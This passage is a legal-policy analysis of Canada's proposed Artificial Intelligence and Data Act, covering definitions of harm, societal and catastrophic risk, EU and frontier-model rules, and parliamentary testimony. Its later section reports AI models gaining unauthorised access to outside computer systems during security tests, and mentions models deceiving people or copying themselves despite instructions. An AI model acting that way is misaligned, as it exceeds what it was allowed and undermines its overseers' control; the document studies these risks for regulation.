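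The journalist Erica Ifill was harsher, calling the definition so "individualized that the legislation is effectively toothless" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 101*, 2023). She cited a 2019 US federal study in which some facial recognition algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. "Toothless" is too strong for this example, because the amended bill covered police systems and the rules on biased output covered race.

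Her point is stronger for systems that assess people for welfare by their income or neighbourhood. The bill took its list of forbidden grounds from the Canadian Human Rights Act, which includes neither. A vendor would have had to treat such a system as biased only if it also disadvantaged people on a listed ground, such as race. Adrian Schauer, who runs the home care software company AlayaCare, gave another example at the same meeting. A model that allocates care might learn that left-handed people can manage with slightly less of it. Left-handedness is not a forbidden ground, so the firm would have had to look for harm to individual patients.

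Gillian Hadfield was more concerned with what she called systemic harm. In her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, she contrasted one person's financial loss with the instability that trading algorithms could cause across a market by reacting to one another. Each firm might test its own algorithm carefully and find nothing wrong. She also thought AI-generated falsehoods could reduce public confidence in elections, and that elaborate frauds could reduce investors' confidence in the Canadian economy.

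Hadfield wanted AIDA's definition of a high-impact system to include any system likely to cause systemic harm. That would have brought more systems under the Act, such as those run by trading firms, but their operators' duty to reduce risks would still have covered only harm to individuals and biased output. To extend that duty to systemic harm, Parliament would also have had to change the definition of harm.

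Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, asked about a loss that is even harder to measure. He said that definitions based on people's health, safety or integrity seemed to overlook AI models that threaten minority cultures, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Suppose a music service recommends slightly fewer French songs each year because English songs keep more listeners. No listener is injured, and most may be happy with what they hear, but after twenty years Quebec could have far fewer working songwriters. Some songwriters would have economic losses, but they could hardly prove that the service caused them.

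Jim Balsillie, the founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, replied that Parliament could make the protection of culture a fundamental right and refer to it throughout the bill. Courts could then apply that right, but they would have to decide how much French music the right requires, or leave that decision to someone else.

### Three dollars each, and a damaged election

Suppose a telephone company's pricing system overcharges ten million customers by three dollars each. The total damage is $30 million, but no customer has lost enough to justify suing alone. A class action could combine their claims if somebody noticed the error and a lawyer thought the case worth bringing.

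AIDA would have handled part of this well. Its definition of harm included any economic loss to an individual, however small, and its services class covered systems that set the cost of services. The company would therefore have had to assess and reduce the risk before launch.

Other parts of the bill depended on a large loss. An operator had to report and shut down a system only for "serious harm", and a loss of three dollars probably wouldn't qualify. Under the text compiled by Austin and colleagues, a person would also have committed a crime by releasing an AI system in order to defraud the public and cause an individual "substantial economic loss", if the system's use then caused such a loss. A fraudster whose system took three dollars from each of ten million people might not have committed this crime, although ordinary fraud law would still have applied. Drafters could fix both problems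 fairly easily by letting regulators and courts add up the losses of all the victims.

Suppose that a political consultancy's AI system sends ten million voters invented quotations from a candidate just before a close election, and enough of them believe it to change the result. The voters have lost no money or property, and few will have suffered psychological harm. Adding up their losses does not capture the damage, because most of them have no loss to count. The defeated candidate may have lost a salary, but paying it back would not repair the election. To cover this damage, a law has to name fair elections as something it protects.

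### Did the rest of the bill fill the gap?

AIDA had several provisions besides its definition of harm that its defenders could cite, including rules on biased output. Those rules would have dealt with much of the discrimination that worried Cofone and Ifill, but they applied only to output that treated an individual worse than others. They would probably not have covered an image generator that nearly always drew doctors as white men, because no particular person receives worse treatment from such a picture.

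The amended bill also required cabinet to consider effects on Canadian society before changing the list of high-impact uses. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry presented this as a response to people who wanted the government to consider "broader cumulative and societal impacts". But the requirement applied to cabinet's decisions about which uses to regulate, and did not require the operator of a listed system to do anything about those impacts.

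The bill's rule on general-purpose systems that generate text, images, audio or video was a better answer. Their makers would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify the output as AI-generated, with free software if necessary. This duty did not depend on harm to anyone. It might have helped in the election example, at least if the consultancy had used fake video. Short quotations in plain text are much harder to mark, and the consultancy could have retyped them or used a foreign model. The minister's department accepted that the technology for marking synthetic media was still "a work in progress".

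In its *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), the Canadian Bankers Association asked for a definition of an AI system that concentrated on "risks and impact on individuals". It was contrasting effects on people with the data that a system processes, so this was not really an argument against covering societal harm. Elsewhere in the brief, the association warned that shutting down a critical system too early could cause more widespread damage than leaving it running, and asked for an exception.

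The banks' request for clear thresholds for "harm" and "serious harm" raises a more serious difficulty, because an operator would find it even harder to judge whether a loss of confidence in elections crosses a threshold than whether a loss of jobs does.

### Could anyone enforce a duty to protect society?

If Parliament had added "societal harm" to the definition, a social media company would have had to reduce the risk that its ranking system damaged public debate, and a regulator would have had to decide whether the company had done enough. People disagree about what healthy debate looks like, often along party lines. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that regulators should write duties with measurable indicators in mind. Damage to public debate has no obvious measurable indicator.

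Smuha accepts that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests breaking such interests into parts. The World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation, already does this in an index that scores countries on the rule of law. An index can show that a country's courts are getting worse, but it is much less useful for deciding whether one company's software is responsible.

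Vague wording can also threaten free speech. Canada once made it a crime to spread false news likely to injure "a public interest". In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down the offence in *R. v. Zundel*, a case about a Holocaust denier, partly because those words could cover so much. A court might accept wider wording in a duty to manage an AI system's risks, since that is different from a crime of publishing. But a platform facing a large fine for harm to society would have good reason to remove lawful posts to be safe.

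Minority groups could suffer most from this, because a rule meant to protect them could silence some of their members. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry noted that moderation systems have trouble with context and may treat people who describe violence against them the same way as people who promote it.

The objection works against an undefined phrase such as "societal harm" but is much weaker against a precise rule. Canadian election law, for example, bans knowingly false claims that a candidate has committed a crime, if the speaker intends to affect the result. A campaign can tell what this rule forbids, though it is so narrow that it would miss many of the invented quotations in the election example.

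### Borrowing from environmental law

Smuha's own proposals depend less on a definition of harm. They would adapt to AI three methods from EU environmental law, which also deals with damage that builds up slowly and affects people far from its source. Environmental law does not rely only on victims who can prove a loss.

Public oversight would begin before anyone used a system. Developers of large projects in the EU must assess the projects' environmental effects, and anyone can comment without showing that the project would harm them. Similarly, a city that wanted AI to help decide welfare claims would publish an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying it. Residents could point out what the city had missed, and independent auditors could examine the system once it was running.

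Public monitoring would look for effects that no single operator can see. The European Environment Agency collects independent information about the environment, and Smuha suggests that a new or existing body do the same for AI's effects on society. This seems especially useful for Hadfield's trading algorithms, because a body with data from every large firm could notice that the algorithms all sell at the same moment. No firm would learn this by testing only its own algorithms.

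The remaining method is to give everyone procedural rights. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 international agreement, lets people request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court. Smuha would create similar rights over AI used by public authorities, and would explore extending them to private systems that shape public life, such as social media.

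The amended AIDA contained little of this. Operators would have had to publish a plain-language description of each high-impact system, and the AI and Data Commissioner would have reported each year on how the Act was working. Nobody would have had to publish the impact assessments, ask for comments on them, or study AI's effects on society as a whole.

These methods are easier to enforce than a ban on societal harm, because a court can easily check whether a city published its assessment. But a city could publish a damning assessment and buy the software anyway. Legislators would still have to decide which systems need an assessment, and Smuha acknowledges that this makes defining a societal interest urgent. The environmental model has had failures too. In 2017 a United Nations committee found that the EU itself had not fully given people the access to courts that the Aarhus Convention requires.

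### How far could Ottawa go?

Under Canada's constitution, Parliament regulates international and interprovincial trade, while the provinces are responsible for "property and civil rights", which include most contracts, employment and consumer protection. AIDA rested mainly on the trade power. Its first stated purpose was to regulate trade in AI systems, and its main duties applied only to systems made available or used in international or interprovincial trade.

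Canada's division of powers limits any federal AI law, but it may sometimes favour a law about harm across society over one about harm to individuals. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a federal plan to regulate the whole securities industry because day-to-day regulation belonged to the provinces. In 2018 it accepted a narrower plan aimed at systemic risk in national markets. A federal rule about trading algorithms that could destabilise those markets might therefore be easier to defend under the constitution than a rule about software that one Ontario employer uses to hire staff. Parliament can also legislate for federal elections.

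Minority culture is a harder case. The federal government regulates broadcasting, but it would have difficulty presenting a general duty to protect Quebec's culture as a regulation of trade. Such a duty would also be politically awkward, since Garon complained that the federal government already behaved as if it "alone were responsible for regulating modernity" and asked what role Quebec should have.

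Balsillie said that Quebec had the most to lose, because AIDA set a lower standard than the province's own privacy law and would prevail in any conflict between the two. Companies, he said, would then move to wherever the rules were weaker. Balsillie was probably too pessimistic about the conflict. Federal law generally prevails only if a company cannot obey both laws or if the provincial law defeats the federal one's purpose, and a company can usually follow a stricter provincial rule without breaking a looser federal one. Companies could leave Quebec for weaker rules with or without AIDA.

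The EU once had a similar problem. Smuha explains that its treaties did not originally mention the environment, so its first environmental laws relied on its power over the internal market. A power over trade can support a law that protects society, provided the law is still connected to trade. The constitutional objection limits what Ottawa could put in a single Act, and is weakest where the damage crosses provincial borders.

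### Do the EU's references to groups create duties?

Cofone held up the EU's AI Act as a model because it refers to the public interest and to a "plurality of persons". The Commission's original proposal was much narrower and would have banned manipulative AI only if it was likely to cause a person physical or psychological harm. Vergnolle (2021), in *Identifying harm in manipulative artificial intelligence practices*, objected that this left out financial harm and harm to groups. Vergnolle also noted that EU law has no general definition of harm, so a company might have to check the law of every country where it operated.

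The final Act's main ban on manipulation covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and the harm need not be physical or psychological. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, quoted a draft definition of "significant risk" that mentioned effects on a plurality of persons or a particular group. Legislators left that definition out of the final Act, but the Commission must consider such effects before it adds to the list of high-risk uses.

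The Act now refers to groups and shared interests in several places, with very different legal effects.

| Part of the EU AI Act | What it refers to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Democracy, the rule of law, the environment | Nothing by itself, though courts can use it to interpret other parts |
| Main ban on manipulation | Harm to a person or group | Companies must not supply or use such systems |
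| Risk management | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce the risks |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Groups likely to be affected | Public bodies and some businesses must assess the risks before using certain high-risk systems |
| Powers over systems that follow the rules but remain risky | Fundamental rights and other public interests | National authorities must order the company to act |

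Some of these are real duties that go further than AIDA. Fundamental rights include free expression and equal treatment, so a provider may have to reduce a risk even if nobody would lose money or be injured. Most of these rights belong to individuals, though, and a general loss of trust in elections is not clearly covered by any of them.

The Act deals with elections more directly through its list of high-risk uses, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The maker of such a system will have duties whether or not anyone can show that a particular voter was harmed. The list covers the consultancy's system in the election example, but probably not a general chatbot that someone else uses to write the quotations, because the chatbot isn't intended to influence votes.

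People can also complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act without showing that it harmed them. Smuha had criticised the 2021 proposal for leaving this out. The authority decides what to do with the complaint, so this right is weaker than the right to go to court that Smuha wanted.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, contains a more explicit duty to protect society. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce their risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes", and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their global revenue. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the Commission opened a case against the company over its handling of election risks. The Commission could do this without finding a voter who had personally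 suffered a loss, but it had to judge whether TikTok's precautions were adequate, and the law sets no figure for acceptable risk to an election.

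## Can it cover catastrophic risk from general-purpose models?

A harm-based law can in one respect deal with a catastrophe more easily than with a damaged election, because a court can name the victims of a catastrophe. If someone used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon and killed 10,000 people with it, each death would be physical harm to an individual, which fits AIDA's definition of harm. A developer could not have argued that "an individual" meant only one victim, because under the federal Interpretation Act words in the singular include the plural.

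The bill's main duties had no minimum probability either. A company responsible for a covered system had to mitigate risks of harm that "could result" from its use. Business groups wanted a threshold to exclude minor risks, but a threshold based on probability could also have excluded unlikely disasters. Under the amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the minister could order a company to withdraw a system whose use created "a risk of imminent and serious harm". The 2022 text had required the risk itself to be serious. The new wording may have made it easier to act on a small chance of a large disaster, but only if the disaster was imminent.

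Gillian Hadfield's *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* argued that AIDA's focus on individual harm left out the "potentially catastrophic" risks of large models. This criticism is fair for a market crash but less so for mass deaths, which are harm to individuals. The bill's more serious gaps concerned how likely the harm had to be, when the duties began, which uses the developer intended, and who owned the property that an attack damaged.

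### The section 39 offence

Most of AIDA's duties applied only to certain classes of system, but section 39 applied to any AI system. It made releasing a system a crime in some cases where the system then did serious harm. A court could have fined a company up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and sent an individual to prison for up to five years less a day. In the text that Austin and colleagues reproduce, a prosecutor relying on physical harm or property damage had to prove that:

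- the accused knew that the system was "likely" to injure someone seriously, in body or mind, or to do substantial damage to something an individual owned, or was reckless about whether it was
- the accused made the system available for use, without a lawful excuse
- the use of the system caused harm or damage of that kind

Suppose a developer releases a model knowing there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that somebody will use it to kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is ten, and few regulators would tolerate a consumer product that they expected to kill ten people. But harm with a probability of 0.01% is not "likely" on any ordinary reading, so the developer would not have committed the offence even if the attack then happened.

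A medical chatbot with 100,000 users, each facing a separate one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying because of bad advice, has the same expected number of deaths, ten, and the same risk per person. But the chance that at least one user dies is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or about 99.995%. Serious harm to an individual is almost certain, so releasing this chatbot could have been a crime. The offence therefore covered risks that many people run separately, but not a risk that would strike all of them at once.

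Real developers don't know these probabilities precisely, and their uncertainty might have brought some of them back within the offence. In Canadian criminal law, a person is reckless if they see a risk and take it anyway without justification. Suppose a company's safety team thinks a disaster is very unlikely, but sees a one-in-twenty chance that its tests are badly wrong and serious harm is likely. If the company went ahead, it might have been reckless about whether harm was likely. But a company that never tested for dangerous abilities would have fewer documents showing that it saw the danger. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to show that the accused suspected the truth and chose not to look.

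Drafters could have replaced "likely" with a test that weighed the probability of harm against its severity. Such a test would suit a regulator better than a criminal court, where a jury would have to decide beyond reasonable doubt whether the developer had recognised a risk that experts still dispute.

Section 39 could also have missed serious attacks on companies. Suppose criminals use a released model to wipe a shipping company's computers, and the company loses $2 billion and lays off 5,000 workers. The damage to the computers would not have counted, because they are not an individual's property. The workers' economic loss would have counted only if the person who released the model intended to defraud the public. If the attack had hit a hospital and patients had died, their deaths would have counted, but the prosecutor would still have had to prove that such harm was likely and that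 the developer knew this or was reckless about it.

The offence also required release and actual harm. A developer that lost control of a model during a test had not made it available for use, so it would not have committed the offence however many people died. A developer whose released model nearly caused a disaster would not have committed it either. Criminal negligence causing death, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, would have filled some of this gap because it does not require a product to have been released, but it too applies only after someone has died.

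A penalty imposed after the harm is a weak deterrent when the harm is large enough. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would have been $1 billion, which is $10,000 per death if 100,000 people died. Prison might worry executives more, but prosecutors would have to identify those responsible. Jennifer Quaid, the University of Ottawa law professor, told INDU that she was astonished by how heavily the bill relied on criminal law. To convict an organisation, she said, a prosecutor must know who did what and how much authority they had. She warned that the law is "just window decoration" unless it forces that information out, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

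### What the 2023 amendments added

The November 2023 amendments largely closed the gap left by a test of intended use. Nobody sells a chatbot as a tool for making weapons, and none of the seven high-impact classes mentions weapons or cyberattacks, so that test would have missed a chatbot's most dangerous uses. The amendments added a category for general-purpose systems, which covered any AI system designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including ones nobody had considered during its development. The category had no minimum level of capability, so it would have included both a frontier model and a basic AI office assistant, though regulations could have treated them differently.

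Before offering such a system for the first time, a company would have had to:

- assess the adverse impacts that could result from any reasonably foreseeable use
- establish measures to assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from those uses, and test whether the mitigation worked
- build in whatever features for human oversight the regulations prescribed
- describe the system's capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language
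- have a qualified third party assess whether it had complied

The bill required a third-party assessment for general-purpose systems but not for high-impact ones. After a serious incident, the operator of a general-purpose system had the same duties as the operator of a high-impact one. A company that changed a system in a way that altered its risks or could weaken its safeguards had to treat the result as a new system and meet the requirements again before releasing it.

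These duties would have covered the one-in-ten-thousand attack that section 39 missed, if it was reasonably foreseeable. Developers were already discussing weapons and cyberattacks in 2023, so they could hardly have called those uses unforeseeable. Abilities that nobody has discovered are harder to foresee, because a company can test only for abilities it thinks to look for. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, told INDU that OpenAI's own researchers had not known that GPT-4 would develop the ability to deceive people.

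### Assess one thing, mitigate another

These duties had the same gap as those for high-impact systems. A company had to assess "adverse impacts", which were undefined, but had to mitigate only the risks of harm and biased output. Suppose the assessment showed that a foreign government could use the model to steal defence secrets. The company would have had to record this, because it is clearly an adverse impact for Canada. But it would have had no express duty to prevent the theft unless it could also foresee injury or loss to particular people.

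The gap would have been smaller for an attack on a company, because a large attack would almost certainly cost some workers or customers money, and that counted as harm. But the developer's duty would have concerned those people's losses, not the company's. The third-party assessor would not have closed the gap, because its job was to check whether the developer had met the bill's duties, not whether the system was safe.

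Cabinet could have filled the gap with a regulation requiring developers to protect defence secrets or critical infrastructure. Parliament would then have relied on cabinet to protect against the largest risks, when MPs already disliked the bill for leaving too much to cabinet.

A frontier developer might also have avoided the general-purpose category by publishing only a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download, as developers sometimes do. The amended bill distinguished an AI *system*, which uses a model to make inferences, from a *machine learning model*, which it defined as a digital representation of patterns in data. A file of weights fits the definition of a model better, so the developer could have argued that it had not released a general-purpose system. The bill did impose duties for models, but only for those made available for use in high-impact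 systems, and these duties required measures against biased output, not harm. A court might have rejected the developer's argument, but it would have been better for the bill to rule it out.

### From development to release

The 2022 text applied to people who designed, developed, released or operated AI systems. If regulations had classed frontier models as high-impact, a company could have had to manage their risks while still building them. The amendments replaced this with a new section 5.1, which limited the main part of the Act to systems and models "made available" in international or interprovincial trade, and to the operation of systems used in such trade. The department said companies would not need to show compliance during research and development.

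This change was sensible for most AI. A CV-ranking tool can't cause anyone to be rejected until someone uses it, and a law that made researchers document every experiment would mostly have produced paperwork about systems that were never released. The department also wanted to match the EU's AI Act, and developers had complained about responsibilities that went beyond their role.

The change makes less sense for a model that could be dangerous before anyone buys it. Harris told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2023) that the law should cover development for two reasons. A powerful model is worth stealing as soon as its developer starts building it, and accidents and loss of control become more dangerous as the model gains abilities during development. He testified on 5 December 2023, a week after the minister had sent the committee amendments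 that moved the law away from covering development.

### What witnesses asked for

Harris wanted the most far-reaching change. He asked Parliament to set a level of capability, and "therefore a level of computing power", above which nobody could develop a model until they had proved that it would not have certain dangerous capabilities. He told the committee that frontier researchers expected AI to help design biological weapons and carry out catastrophic cyberattacks within a few years. He thought a law based on the risks of current systems would probably fail, because nobody could predict what the next, larger model would be able to do.

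Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of the committee, asked whether computing power determined how dangerous a model was. Harris agreed that it was not so simple, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a model trained on biological data can become dangerous at a smaller size. He still considered computing power the best indicator available, and suggested that regulators should set the figure because any number in the Act would soon be out of date. He also said that the ban he was proposing would last only until scientists could predict dangerous abilities.

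His other request concerned models that anyone can download. On his reading, AIDA would have allowed him to train and publish a model that could design and carry out crippling cyberattacks. This was partly wrong, because he could have committed an offence under section 39 if serious harm to individuals was likely and then occurred. But the section could not have stopped him from publishing the model, and an order to shut it down would achieve very little once other people had copies.

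Hadfield proposed a less demanding measure, a national registry of large models. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a bank building on a new model would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. She compared this to the rules for companies that handle nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Registration need not bring other duties at first, though it could lead to licensing later.

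Yoshua Bengio wanted an immediate reporting duty, which would also have created a registry, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament*. Regulators would use developers' disclosures about their safety and security measures to write requirements for future permits. Bengio also wanted developers to demonstrate that a system was safe before they finished training it. Such systems cost billions to build, so much of the burden would fall on companies that could afford it.

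Bengio asked Parliament to add "national security risks and societal threats" to the high-impact categories, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. His examples were abilities a system might have, such as helping someone design weapons, manipulating people as well as a human could, or copying itself despite instructions not to. To cover such systems, Parliament would have had to add a class to the schedule and also change the definition, so that a dangerous ability could make a system high-impact whatever its developer intended. A new class needed this change because the classes covered only *intended* uses, and no ordinary developer intends its product to threaten national security.

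Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, also wanted the law to cover capabilities. In his opening statement, published in AIGS Canada's *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, he described two dangers from AI that surpasses human intelligence. The first was weaponisation. He argued that if a human can design or use a weapon of mass destruction, a system smarter than humans can too. The second was that people might be unable to stop such a system if it began to act against them. He called for "banning or regulating high risk use cases and capabilities" but did not tell the committee which capabilities he meant or how to measure them. He thought the minister's amendments were a good step.

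The proposals from Harris, Hadfield and Bengio differ mainly in how early they would apply and how much a developer would have to prove.

| Witness | What the developer must do | When | Would it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Prove that the model will lack certain dangerous abilities | Before development goes past a set level of computing power | Yes |
| Hadfield | Register the model and disclose basic facts about it | By the time of deployment | Possibly, but the ban on using unregistered models would have little effect |
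| Bengio | Register the system and demonstrate its safety | Before training ends | Yes |

### The case for leaving it out

The sceptics' better argument was that nobody could measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, even if one was possible, and that a law has to be based on something measurable. If a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing 100,000 deaths, the expected toll is ten; if the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is 0.01. No test available in 2023 could distinguish these two models. A regulator that multiplies a guess by a very large number of deaths can justify almost any restriction. Harris's evidence consisted largely of forecasts and of what researchers at the leading laboratories were telling one another, while biased hiring tools were already denying people jobs.

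Harris's ceiling would also require developers to prove a negative. A company can show that its testers failed to get weapon designs out of a model, but it can't prove that nobody ever will get them out. Unless regulators accepted less than proof, a ban meant to last "until we can" predict a model's abilities might never end.

Canada's limited reach strengthened the sceptics' case. Jean-François Gagné, an AI strategy adviser, told the committee that bad actors would "just take their model to the country next door" and put it on the internet. Canadian start-ups would then have carried costs that the most dangerous developers avoided. He preferred rules based on how AI is used, partly because a company can get much better results from a small model by using more computing power when it runs. Brad Vis, the Conservative who had doubted the department's capacity to regulate AI, wondered whether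 MPs were fooling themselves to think they could stop such risks at all. Bengio replied that nothing offered a full guarantee but that it would be "foolish not to try", according to openparliament.ca. He thought protecting Canadians from foreign developers might be more a job for national security spending than for AIDA.

These arguments are strong against Harris's ceiling, because a mistake in setting it could stop useful research for years, but they are much weaker against a registry. Hadfield's version needs no estimate of the probability of disaster, since companies would report only facts they already have. It would also help with the sceptics' main complaint, because officials can guess at risk better when they know what developers are building and testing. Canada could not have forced a foreign developer to register, but it could have kept an unregistered model out of Canadian businesses.

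Putting responsibility on the people who use AI, as the sceptics prefer, is a weak safeguard against deliberate misuse. Adrian Schauer of AlayaCare warned the same committee against placing too much accountability on those who develop models. His point is reasonable for the problem he was discussing, bias in allocating health care, because a health authority can check what a tool recommends and answer for its decision. But someone who wants to build a weapon will not carry out an impact assessment, so the developer may be the only party both able and willing to take precautions.

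### Tests that reached real systems

By 2026, part of the debate rested on actual incidents rather than forecasts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

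The incidents provide little evidence about the probability of mass deaths, but they show that a model can affect outsiders before its developer sells it, or while the developer is testing it apart from its product. Would the amended AIDA have applied if it had been in force and a Canadian company had been responsible?

The amended bill probably would not have covered these incidents. One involved an early version of a model, and the department had said that companies would not have to show compliance during research and development. Even if a model was already on sale, the version in these tests ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released models. Under the amended bill, a change that could make safeguards less effective created a distinct system, so the developer could have argued that it had released the version with safeguards and not the one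 involved in the incident. If the developer had supplied the model to an outside firm for testing, a regulator might have replied that this counted as making it available, but the bill did not clearly settle whether it did.

Another obstacle would have been that the affected systems belonged to organisations, so any damage to them was not damage to an individual's property. Unless the access had seriously harmed particular people, or shown that safeguards against such harm were failing, the company would have had no duty to report it.

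The 2022 text would have solved only the problem of timing. It applied to developers, so if regulations had classified the model as high-impact, the company would have needed measures to control its risks during development. But those measures would have covered only biased output and harm to individuals. To cover incidents like these properly, Parliament would have had to extend both when the duties applied and which victims they covered.

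Anthropic's search for incidents also shows a weakness in the duty to investigate. An operator had to act when it had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, but a company that has not looked may have no such grounds. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). The first search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which the company found only after identifying more transcripts in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

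One company's disclosure thus led another to discover what its own models had done. This is good evidence for Quaid's 2023 proposal that companies report at regular intervals, in a standard form, instead of waiting for the Commissioner to demand information. Regular reports would have given a Canadian developer a reason to search its records before a competitor's disclosure prompted it to.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, so a similar test by a Canadian federal institute would have been outside the Act even if the model was already on the market.

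### Models that companies keep to themselves

A law that applies only once a model is released also gives companies a reason not to release it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

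Keeping a dangerous model away from the public removes some risks, especially deliberate misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the model, or it could act in ways its developer cannot control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. Under the amended AIDA, the company's legal responsibility would in most cases have started later.

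Section 5.1 left one way to reach internal models, because the Act would have applied to companies operating a system "used in the course of international or interprovincial trade", even if they never offered it to anyone. Suppose a Canadian laboratory used an unreleased model to write software it sold abroad. A regulator could have argued that the laboratory was using the model in trade, and so had to manage its risks, provide human oversight and report serious incidents. The laboratory would also have had to carry out any assessments it had skipped that the bill required before a release.

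That argument would have been strongest if companies kept their best models internal but gave outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics, a possibility Mills describes. A company that sold a model's results to customers across a border would clearly be trading in the model's work. The argument would have been much weaker for a model that a company used only in its own research, for example to help design the next model. Some newer frontier laws deal with internal use directly, but whether AIDA covered it would have depended on how a court read the word "trade".

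## How do frontier laws define what they cover?

Frontier laws place duties on a developer because of the model it built or because of its size, whatever its customers use the model for. The developer can mostly find out whether it is covered from its own records, such as those showing how much computation it used in training. The European Union, California and South Korea have such laws in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators still had to define harm in these laws, but mainly to settle which risks a covered developer must manage.

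### Two classes of model in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers could dispute both phrases, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. Under its statement of 1 August 2025, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros. Developers of all these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

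Heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3 defines high impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

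The capability test is hard to apply by itself. Read literally, it would cover only the leading model and its equals, so the set of covered models would change whenever a rival released something better. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads it more loosely, as covering any of the most advanced models of the time, but a developer still can't tell how far behind the leader its model must be to fall outside the test. Article 51 therefore adds a compute threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), this total includes almost all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

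A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption at the same time. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the rebuttal must rest on the model's capabilities. Evidence of good safeguards therefore doesn't seem to help, because safeguards mainly limit what users can get out of a model.

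The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. The European Union's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its reach in the EU market. The Commission presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Because reach is separate from ability, a fairly ordinary model could in principle qualify because thousands of businesses depend on it. The scale of use would also have counted in Canada's 2022 approach.

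The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to doing so in April 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### Which risks count as systemic

The developer of a model in the class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to people's health, security or rights, or to "the society as a whole".

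This definition doesn't require an individual victim, so it can cover a damaged election or a loss of trust in the courts, which Canada's definition of harm left out. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a developer can't tell how large an effect on society is too large, or even which effects to look for first.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers somewhere to start. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. Its safety chapter names four risks that a signatory must always assess:

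- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model
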